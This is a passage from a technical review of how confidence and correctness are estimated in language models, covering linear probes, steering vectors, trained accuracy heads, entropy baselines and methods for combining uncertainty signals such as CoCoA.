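In both Gemma models, the weights of the decision and correctness probes were almost orthogonal, with cosines of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3. This doesn't mean that the probes' outputs are uncorrelated. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between their linear outputs is:

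r = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √[(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)]

Suppose the activations have only two entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the entries correlate at 0.80 across questions. One probe outputs the first entry and another outputs the second. Their weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine between the weight vectors is 0, but the probes' outputs correlate at 0.80.

Steering vectors for these signals would be nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. When the first entry is high, the second tends to be high too, so the difference in averages points along (1, 0.8) for the first signal and (0.8, 1) for the second. Probe weights and steering vectors can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same two signals.

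Removing the second steering vector from the first leaves (0.22, −0.18). Steering along this remainder raises the first signal but also lowers the second instead of holding it constant. In the Gemma 4 experiment, this kind of side effect could have strengthened or weakened the result. A more direct control would be to fit a token-probability probe and check that its output stays the same during steering.

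The formula is also useful with real models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used it to compare probes for different kinds of truthfulness. The formula predicted how well a probe would work outside its own domain with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

There are theoretical reasons to expect the two kinds of direction to differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a model represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction that reads it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses why ordinary regression probes find directions that work badly as interventions. Such a probe's weight along each principal component of the activations is the component's covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a component that hardly varies can receive a large weight.

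Noise also pushes cosines towards zero. Two random directions in 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. If only 4% of the squared length of each probe's weights lay along the true direction, a true cosine of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.02. A researcher can check for this by fitting the same probe separately to two halves of the questions. If the two sets of weights are also nearly orthogonal, the researcher can learn little from the cosine between different probes.

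### Accuracy and confidence in smaller models

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct, using a prompt that asked only for an answer. They fitted a second probe to verbal confidence, using a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem but not to solve it. In the Qwen2.5 base model, the first probe reached a held-out R² of 0.55 and the second reached 0.85. The cosine between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

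Miao and Ungar conclude that accuracy and verbal confidence occupy separate parts of the activation space. Because a single cosine could miss shared structure, they also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for verbal confidence. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets. The verbal probe kept 96–99% of its R² after they removed the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% after they removed the verbal ones.

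These results suggest that the two signals are largely separate but not completely independent. When Miao and Ungar looked for the most strongly correlated combinations of five directions from each set, the correlation reached 0.40 in one layer and was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most others. Two sets of directions can therefore look almost randomly oriented relative to each other even when their signals are moderately correlated. The overlap in explained variance was small, since one set's directions explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other signal.

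The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences in averages instead of probe weights, the cosine rose to 0.26 for the prompt that asked only for confidence. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem may have been enough to cause the change.

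Steering along the verbal direction changed the stated confidence in all three models. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's average rating rose from 23% under the strongest negative steering to 99% under the strongest positive steering. The effect was much smaller for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, where its average rating rose from 53% to 64%. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that confidence directions could steer the ratings of reasoning models.

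Miao and Ungar built their steering vector by comparing the same question under instructions that encouraged higher or lower confidence. This removes differences in difficulty, but also most of what makes the model more likely to answer one question correctly than another. The vector shows how to change the confidence rating, but it doesn't identify the information that normally determines the rating.

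### Whether the extra information is about correctness

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. For the three base models, ECE fell from 15–36% to 3–11%. This suggests that the activations contained information about accuracy that the original ratings didn't reflect well. But the improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on answers with known accuracy, so it isn't evidence that the verbal signal itself contained that information.

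*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found small groups of model components that inflate verbal confidence across datasets. Intervening on a few of them improved calibration. So part of a confidence rating can have a clear internal cause and still be no reason to trust the answer. The improvement in calibration could come from lowering every rating, without improving discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

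The multiple-choice results suggest that a richer confidence state is not necessarily a more accurate one. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3's activations before the answer explained much of both verbal confidence and token probability. But a probe for correctness on those activations reached an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token probability.

A removal test would be more useful than steering after the answer. By then the answer is already right or wrong, so steering can't test whether a direction is about correctness. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes more precise removal methods and a control that removes the same amount of random information.

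In Gemma 4, this test would remove the verbal remainder from the decision prompt and check whether the model became worse at withholding wrong answers. If only the overall abstention rate changed, the direction would affect how often the model answers but not how well it recognises errors. If the difference in abstention between right and wrong answers shrank more than in the random control, the model would be using information about correctness that the token-probability direction did not capture.

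## What probes and trained heads add to the model's outputs

The two Gemma 4 probes in the commitment experiment used the same activations, but one predicted later abstention far better than the other predicted correctness. How much a probe adds to token probabilities or sampling therefore depends on its training target.

### The training label decides what a probe reads

A model computes its next-token probabilities from the final-layer activations at the current token, so those activations contain all the information in the probabilities. A linear probe uses only one weighted sum of them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) states formally that a training label selects one function of the hidden states but adds no information. Two probes on the same activations can therefore give very different readings, and neither necessarily captures the information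 in the token probabilities. Entropy, for example, isn't a weighted sum of the activations, so it may add information to a linear probe's output even though the activations determine it.

Suppose two models each answer the question about Brazil's former capital ten times. One answers "Rio" seven times, and the other answers "Salvador" every time. When prompted to judge its own most common answer, each model labels it wrong.

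| Training label | Model that mostly names Rio | Model that always names Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 1 | 0 |
| Share of samples that are correct | 0.7 | 0 |
| Share of samples that agree with the answer | 0.7 | 1 |
| Whether the model's verdict on its answer is correct | 0 | 1 |

A probe that learned the third label well would score the wrong answer higher than the right one.

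*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares two of these labels on programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged each one with a single "Yes" or "No". From the same pass, Campos and colleagues predicted whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict was correct.

A linear probe is poorly suited to predicting whether a model's verdict is correct. If one direction in the activations measures the evidence that a program is correct, and the model says "Yes" when this evidence is positive, then verdicts should be most accurate when the evidence is strong either way and least accurate in the middle. A linear probe can't fit that pattern. One method that Campos and colleagues tested avoids this problem by training a probe to predict the verdict itself and using the distance of its output from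 one half as the score. The probe uses only a small part of the activations, chosen because copying that part from the model's pass on one program into its pass on another also transfers the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the verdict's own probability, and still 0.09 higher when the programming language changed. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others.

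A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy, which requires no answer key. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that such probes detected hallucinations on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained on accuracy did. A researcher who already has ten samples per question should gain little from an entropy probe, since the samples measure entropy directly. The probe might still have a small unique share, because entropy from ten samples is noisy and the probe may average out some of the noise. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) trained two probes on the same questions, one to predict correctness and the other to predict whether entropy was above its median. It then combined the measured entropy with the correctness probe, which is more likely than the entropy probe to add information the samples lack.

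### What a head trained on accuracy tracks

A head trained to predict accuracy may track something else. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The five datasets were MMLU-Pro with four or ten options, the medical questions of MedMCQA with four, and generated arithmetic problems with four or ten.

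They calculated two quantities from the option probabilities of each original model. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability.

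Yax and colleagues added a linear head and small trainable weight matrices to each model, then trained both to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. The test questions came from topics absent from training, such as ophthalmology in the medical set and easy multiplication in the arithmetic set.

The trained head's output had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the percentages the models stated before training. What the head tracked depended on the dataset, as the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B in one training run show:

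| Training and test topics | Head's correlation with accuracy | Head's correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The pattern is the same but weaker in the averages over all ten models. The correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

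### Why the plots are U-shaped

When Yax and colleagues plotted the head's output against accuracy on the medical questions, the points formed a U. The head gave high scores to questions the model got right with near certainty, but also to many that it got wrong with near certainty. A head that tracks consistency would do exactly this:

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
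|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

On arithmetic, the head's output rose almost linearly with accuracy. The plot of its output against consistency was a sideways U, because at high consistency a head that tracks accuracy scores some questions near 1 and others near 0.

Tracking consistency may be the best a head can do when it can't tell which option is right. Suppose it knows only how the probability is spread, and an option with probability p is right a fraction p of the time. If option k is right, the model's accuracy is pₖ, and this happens with probability pₖ. The best prediction of accuracy is therefore:

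expected accuracy = Σ pₖ²

This is itself a measure of concentration. It is 0.94 for the first and third rows of the table and 0.25 for the second, which is the lowest possible value with four options. That matches the medical results, in which the head never predicted an accuracy below 25% even though the true accuracy was often close to zero.

If this explanation is right, then on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions the head adds almost nothing to the option probabilities, which a single ordinary pass provides without any training. On free-text questions, however, a head could replace the repeated sampling needed to measure the spread of answers.

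### Distance from the training data

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to see whether arithmetic itself was responsible for the accurate predictions. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the other datasets. The predictions of models trained on medical or MMLU-Pro questions tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. The arithmetic test topic, easy multiplication, is closer to its training topics, easy addition and harder multiplication, than the medical test topic, ophthalmology, is to the other medical specialties.

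They then measured this closeness for individual questions. An embedding model turned each question and its options into a vector, and the distance was the average cosine distance to the 100 nearest training questions. For each question they also calculated:

Δe = |accuracy − head| − |consistency − head|

The head's output is closer to accuracy when Δe is negative and closer to consistency when it is positive. Across 38,581 test questions, each scored after training on each of the five datasets, Δe had a correlation of 0.49 with distance. The values were averages over all ten models and five training runs.

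Pooling could produce much of this correlation. About a quarter of the points are arithmetic questions scored by heads trained on arithmetic, and these points have both short distances and negative Δe. Calculating the correlation separately for each pair of training and test datasets would show whether distance matters for individual questions or mainly distinguishes arithmetic from the rest.

The order of learning fits the distance account. The correlation with consistency peaked early in training. On the medical and MMLU-Pro data, accuracy tracking appeared later, and only on the training questions.

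Yax and colleagues also moved the head to the middle of the network, where the option probabilities are not yet available. Its average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. It tracked consistency just as strongly as before, so that tracking doesn't come simply from reading the final probabilities. On arithmetic, however, the head no longer tracked accuracy much better than consistency. The correlation of Δe with distance also fell, to 0.07.

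Yax and colleagues suggest that accuracy tracking works like an outside observer's knowledge of which topics the model is good at. We doubt that such knowledge can produce a correlation of 0.99 within a single kind of arithmetic problem. Training on 108,000 problems may instead have taught the network to do the arithmetic better than the original model could. The network could then identify the right option and estimate how much probability the original model gave that option. Checking whether the trained network can pick the right answers would test this.

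### What a partial correlation would add

The study compares two plain correlations, which can't show how much the head adds beyond consistency. Accuracy and consistency are related, since a capable model is usually right when its probabilities are concentrated. A head could therefore correlate at 0.81 with accuracy only because it tracks consistency. The partial correlation of the head with accuracy, controlling for consistency, would show what the head adds, but computing it also requires the correlation between accuracy and consistency, which Yax and colleagues don't report. The table shows what the partial correlation would be for Qwen3.5-9B under three assumptions.

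| Assumed correlation between accuracy and consistency | Partial correlation, medical | Partial correlation, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | −0.24 | 0.99 |

On arithmetic, the partial correlation is at least 0.97 whatever the missing figure is, so the head clearly adds information. On medical questions, the published correlations are consistent with a head that adds a moderate amount of information, none, or misleading information. Because the relationships are curved, the control should also include Σ pₖ² or a flexible function of all the option probabilities.

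Whether trained heads track more than consistency matters most for errors a model makes every time. In tests by Tan and colleagues, probes caught many of these errors when trained on the same dataset they were tested on. If heads mostly track consistency on unfamiliar questions, that advantage may not carry over to new subjects.

### Probes compared with entropy

Two experiments from November 2026 compare probes directly with entropy. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B 4,000 PopQA questions and allowed them to reply "I don't know". Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled ones. Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict when none of the six answers would be correct, and compared it with the entropy of the first answer token.

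The table shows how much AUROC changed when the probe was added to a logistic regression on entropy, for three comparisons. An asterisk marks intervals that exclude zero.

| Comparison | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with a correct answer among the samples, against errors without one | +0.12* | −0.07 | +0.17* |
| The same comparison with abstentions included | +0.30* | +0.16* | +0.38* |
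| Uncertain errors against confident errors | −0.01* | +0.02 | −0.03* |

The large gains in the second row are weak evidence that the probe detects wrong answers. The models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, so abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the cases that the probe learned to flag. A model that puts high probability on "I don't know" has low entropy but gives no correct answer, which is the same problem that refusals cause for semantic entropy. In this comparison, entropy performed close to or below chance for Llama and Gemma.

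The first row is more relevant to errors, but only 33 to 71 questions per model had a wrong greedy answer and a correct answer among the samples. With just five samples, a correct answer that has a 15% chance of appearing in each one would be missing from all five 44% of the time, so some questions are probably in the wrong group.

In the third row, a confident error is a wrong answer that at least four of the five samples repeat, and an uncertain error is one that at most two repeat. First-token entropy, which measures nearly the same thing, had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. Entropy's lowest AUROC, for Qwen, rose to 0.84 without the 107 questions on which the model wrote a block of reasoning before answering. The probe and entropy each did best on the comparison closest to its own definition.

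Separate AUROCs can mislead because they don't show how much information two signals share. For Qwen, across all questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.877 and entropy had 0.879, but using both raised the AUROC by 0.07. The two signals therefore contained different information, although much of it may again concern abstention.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested whether a probe can predict when irrelevant details will affect a model's confidence. They wrote groups of four physics problems that differ only in such a detail. In one group, each problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and mentions a different laboratory floor area. Qwen2.5 7B answered all four correctly, but the log-probability of the answer fell by 1.03 between the smallest area and the largest. They called a group sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5, so the probe's target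 is the stability of the model's confidence rather than the correctness of its answer.

On 135 groups, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier fitted to token entropy. The difference was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. If the difference stayed the same, ruling out zero would take about 1,400 groups.

Adding hidden states to a regression on nine other measurements, including entropy, answer log-probability and prompt length, raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain was −0.001 to +0.137, so the evidence for it is suggestive at best. The nine measurements together did worse than entropy alone, probably because the regression overfitted the small sample, and the regression with hidden states beat the entropy classifier by only 0.045. The probe also used the best of 28 layers, and the intervals don't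 account for that choice.

Mishra and colleagues found that a probe trained on correctness predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.766, almost the same as a probe trained on sensitivity itself. The two probes don't seem to be interchangeable, though, because the sensitivity probe still had an AUROC of 0.738 after the researchers removed what the correctness probe explained.

### Training verbal reports on sampled answers

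A model can also learn to put information from repeated sampling into its stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, from April 2026, Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by a confidence that depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

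The pre-registered plan trained the model only on the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan's decision rule for a negative result was to stop. Cacioli traced the failure to the filter, which had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by almost always writing 95%.

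In an exploratory rerun with all 2,000 questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now rated almost every answer at either 95% or 5%, and it was right on 77.1% of the first group and 22.3% of the second. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence values had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the values and not from practice with the format. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%, so the new confidence values apply to a different and worse set of answers.

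"Self-consistency" is a misleading name for Cacioli's training label, which counts correct answers and so requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent, but its label would be 5%. The count had an AUROC of 0.999 for the correctness of the greedy answer, largely because both depend on the same key. Kadavath and colleagues also built the labels for their trained head by counting correct samples.

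The reported 22.5% loss from compressing this count into one verbal report also understates the difference, because the report's AUROC of 0.774 keeps only 55% of the count's advantage over chance. A linear probe on the original model's last layer reached 0.805 without changing the model's answers, and first-token entropy reached 0.701. Cacioli didn't combine the signals in a regression, so we can't tell whether the trained report adds anything to the probe or to first-token entropy.

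The trained report did less well on MMLU, which was not part of the training, with an AUROC of 0.616. Accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the answer format also changed. The program could read only 66 of the control model's 498 answers, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

### Testing a probe's unique contribution

**Output baselines.** A probe is trained on labelled answers, so the output signals it is compared with should be combined using the same labels. Mishra and colleagues recommend fitting a classifier to those signals and comparing both methods on the same bootstrap samples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares its medical probe with three useful baselines: token entropy, agreement among samples and P(True). But it draws only three samples per question. By the earlier formula, N / (N + 2),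 their repeatability would be about 0.60, so the probe could pick up much of what more samples would have measured.

A probe's advantage over output-based signals can disappear when the output baseline is strong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin's probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions to predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But when agreement among several full answers to the same question was used to decide which questions to abstain on, adding the probe gave no measurable improvement.

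**Text-only baselines.** The best probes in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues beat a bag-of-words classifier, but that is a weak baseline for text that includes reasoning. Kirin also fine-tuned a language model to read the same 48 tokens, and that model predicted correctness about as well as the probe. Much of the information the probe found was therefore available in the text.

The text can also reveal the label. An earlier version of Kirin's test used all the reasoning before the final-answer line, but 56% of the answers Kirin checked had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. For GSM8K, Kirin had cut the text short if the reference answer appeared, so its length depended partly on whether the model was right.

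Prompt length needs a similar check. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* removes the linear effect of prompt length from each of 2,560 activation features, then requires the probe to beat a classifier that uses only length. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because if length has an AUROC of 0.65 and the residualised probe has 0.60, the probe may still add information. Comparing a regression on length alone with one on both length and the probe would measure directly what the probe adds, much as Lee and colleagues controlled for first-token entropy when they tested their difficulty probe.

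**Control labels.** Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do by chance, provided the researcher also repeats the choice of layer and penalty. Training a probe on a related label, such as difficulty or abstention, tests whether the original probe has a special connection to correctness. It has none if the related probe predicts correctness just as well and leaves the original nothing to add. A probe that reads a small part of the activations can also be compared with probes that read random parts of the same size, as Campos and colleagues did.

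Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Kirin did this with 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them.

Probes usually do worse on tasks they weren't trained on. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 on new questions from the training task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type.

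A high AUROC in a new domain still needs to be checked against a control. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.750, but this was not distinguishable from results with shuffled labels (p = 0.37). Campos and colleagues found that probes for program correctness transferred between benchmarks, but largely because they recognised problems on which the model tended to fail. The probes were much less able to pick the best of several programs for the same problem.

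A researcher can measure the probe's unique contribution by fitting two regressions on the original domain, one with only the output signals and one that also includes the probe. The difference between their AUROCs on the new domain, with all weights unchanged, shows how much of that contribution carries over.

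## Combining signals and measuring the gain

A system that decides which answers to pass to a person needs one score per answer, so its designers must choose one signal or combine several. The gain from combining depends on how well each signal predicts correctness and how much the signals overlap.

### How overlap limits the gain

Suppose two signals each have a correlation of r with correctness and ρ with each other. Put both on a standard scale and add them. The sum has a covariance of 2r with correctness and a variance of 2 + 2ρ, so the share of variance it explains is:

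R² = (2r)² / (2 + 2ρ) = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

No other weights would do better, because the signals are equally good. In the table, r is 0.40, so either signal alone explains 0.16 of the variance. The AUROCs are calculated assuming that half the answers are right and that the scores follow a bell curve among right answers and among wrong answers.

| Correlation between the signals | Combined R² | AUROC |
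|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (one signal counted twice) | 0.160 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.178 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.83 |

Adding more signals helps little if they all overlap heavily. If each of k signals has correlation r with the outcome and every pair of signals has correlation ρ, their combined R² is kr² / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. With r = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8, ten signals give an R² of 0.195, and adding more can't raise it above 0.20. With ρ = 0.2 instead, adding a third signal raises R² from 0.267 to 0.343.

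The formula uses observed correlations, so some of the gain may come only from averaging out noise, as in the earlier example with two readings of one hidden quantity.

When one signal is much better than the other, averaging them with equal weights can predict correctness less well than using the better signal alone. In the earlier example, token probability correlated with correctness at 0.50 and verbal confidence at 0.35, and the two correlated with each other at 0.50. Their equally weighted average correlates with correctness at 0.49, slightly less than token probability alone, while regression weights reach 0.51.

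### Rules for combining signals

The simplest rule is to average the signals after putting them on a common scale. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a weighted version called BSDetector, which gives a weight of 0.7 to agreement among samples and 0.3 to the model's judgment of its own answer, scored 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". Two signals can both run from 0 to 1 and still differ in spread. If vote share has a standard deviation of 0.25 and stated confidence has one of 0.05, vote share has five times as much influence on an equal average. Dividing each signal by its standard deviation fixes this and requires no labelled answers.

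Averaging ranks removes differences in scale and needs no labels, but the system has to rank each new answer against a stored batch of earlier ones. Ding tried a rank average on the 50 GPQA questions used to compare agreement with other signals. Its correlation with correctness was 0.30, compared with 0.31 for agreement alone, but its ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.30. The lower ECE may not mean much, because average ranks centre on the middle of the scale and GPT-4.1 mini gets about half of the GPQA questions right. Average confidence would therefore roughly match accuracy regardless of how informative the signals were.

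Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply instead of averaging. They treat the model's other samples as stand-ins for the truth and score an answer y by its expected loss:

U = u(y) × (1 / M) Σ [1 − s(y, yᵢ)]

Here u(y) is an uncertainty based on token probabilities, such as 1 − p or −log p, where p is the probability of the whole answer. M is the number of samples, and s(y, yᵢ) is the similarity between answer y and sample yᵢ, from 0 to 1. The method needs token probabilities, repeated samples and a model to score similarity, but no labelled answers.

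In the Brazilian example, "Rio de Janeiro" had a probability of 0.58, so u is 0.42 if we use 1 − p. Three of the ten samples named another city, so the average dissimilarity is 0.30. Compare this with an answer to another question that has a probability of only 0.20 but matches nine of ten samples in meaning:

| | Rio de Janeiro | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based uncertainty | 0.42 | 0.80 |
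| Average dissimilarity | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Product (CoCoA) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The average gives the other answer a higher uncertainty than Rio, and the product reverses that order. The product is the better choice if the other answer has a low probability only because the model could word it in many ways. However, when every sample agrees, the product is zero whatever the token probability, so CoCoA can't flag errors that the model repeats in every sample. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties, which means accepting fewer answers.

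Logistic regression learns the weights from labelled answers and can give a signal a negative weight when suppression makes one useful. The earlier guideline of ten cases of the rarer outcome per signal means that combining two signals requires at least 20 errors, or about 200 labelled answers if the model is right 90% of the time.

A system can also combine confidences by adding the log-odds, log[c / (1 − c)], of each confidence c. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses this method for pairs of models that debate a question. If two models agree on an answer and each is 80% confident, the combined confidence is 94%, which is justified only if their evidence is independent.

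### How much CoCoA gains

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Task | Probability of the whole answer | Consistency | CoCoA | CoCoA Light |
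|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.481 |
| Translation | 0.379 | 0.410 | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| Summarisation | 0.272 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.303 |

CoCoA improved on consistency alone by only 0.023 in question answering but by 0.097 in translation. In summarisation, consistency was nearly useless for two of the three models, yet multiplying the token-probability score by it still improved on that score alone for all three.

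CoCoA Light replaces the samples with a small network that predicts the average dissimilarity from the model's middle-layer activations. Training the network requires repeated samples but no correctness labels. After training, CoCoA Light needs only one answer from the model per question, the same as token probabilities, and it still did better than them on every task with every model.

Vashurin and colleagues also report that adding the two uncertainties worked less well than multiplying them. But they added the raw scores, and because −log p can be far above 1 for a long output while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, token probabilities could dominate the sum. Standardising both scores first would be a better test of addition.

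The October 2025 comparison by Hobelsberger and colleagues is less favourable to CoCoA. They used Llama 3.2 3B, with ten samples per question for CoCoA and a single answer for token probability.

| Dataset | AUROC, probability of the whole answer | AUROC, CoCoA | ECE, probability of the whole answer | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
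| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

They conclude that CoCoA was the most reliable method overall. That conclusion rests mainly on calibration, since the ten samples barely improved discrimination on three datasets, and discrimination was worse with them on GSM8K. With 310 to 500 questions per dataset, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so the gains on BoolQ and SQuAD could be due to chance. Accuracy on GSM8K was 69% in the token-probability results and 68% in the CoCoA results, so the two scores may not have been computed on exactly the same answers. Vashurin and colleagues warn that general similarity measures can miss small errors in precise reasoning, which might also have hurt CoCoA on arithmetic.

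### Two samples from a reasoning model

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute with reasoning models, because every sample includes a full chain of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) studied how well uncertainty can be estimated from only a few samples. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks, including GSM8K, AIME, GPQA and 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro.

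The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 along with each answer. Verbal confidence was the average stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer, agreement was that answer's share of the votes, and the combination was the simple average of the two. The table gives AUROCs, with the number of samples in the column headings.

| Tasks | Verbal, 1 | Verbal, 2 | Verbal, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Both, 2 | Both, 8 |
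|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other STEM | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Both signals improved with more samples, though agreement started lower and improved faster. On 14 of the 17 tasks, combining the signals with two samples beat either signal alone with eight, sometimes by a small margin. The exceptions were AIME, GPQA and law.

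The headline gain of 0.129 in mathematics is the difference between the combination from two samples and verbal confidence from one. With two samples each, the gain is 0.108. AIME, which has only 60 problems, contributes much of this because verbal confidence scored only 0.672 there, compared with 0.826 for agreement. With two samples, the combination beats the better single signal on each task by an average of 0.057 in mathematics, 0.044 in the other STEM tasks and 0.040 in the humanities. These gains are still useful and require no extra model calls.

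With two samples, vote share can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie on agreement, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Under equal weights, an answer on which the samples disagree can outrank one on which they agree only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher. The combined score therefore ranks answers mostly by agreement, then by stated confidence. This helps explain why Del and colleagues found that changing the weights made little difference.

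Del and colleagues also found that the two signals became more strongly correlated as the number of samples grew. In mathematics, the gain over verbal confidence fell from 0.108 with two samples to 0.070 with eight, which fits the overlap formula. They suggest that the signals capture different information early in sampling and later converge, but falling noise in vote share could produce the same pattern. The repeatability of vote share, estimated earlier as N / (N + 2), rises from 0.50 with two samples to 0.80 with eight. That increase alone would raise a correlation from 0.40 to 0.51.

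### Probabilities behind the stated number

Token probabilities can also refine a verbal report without any extra samples. When a model writes "95", it assigns probabilities to other digits too. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, from August 2026, uses them to calculate an expected value:

c = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

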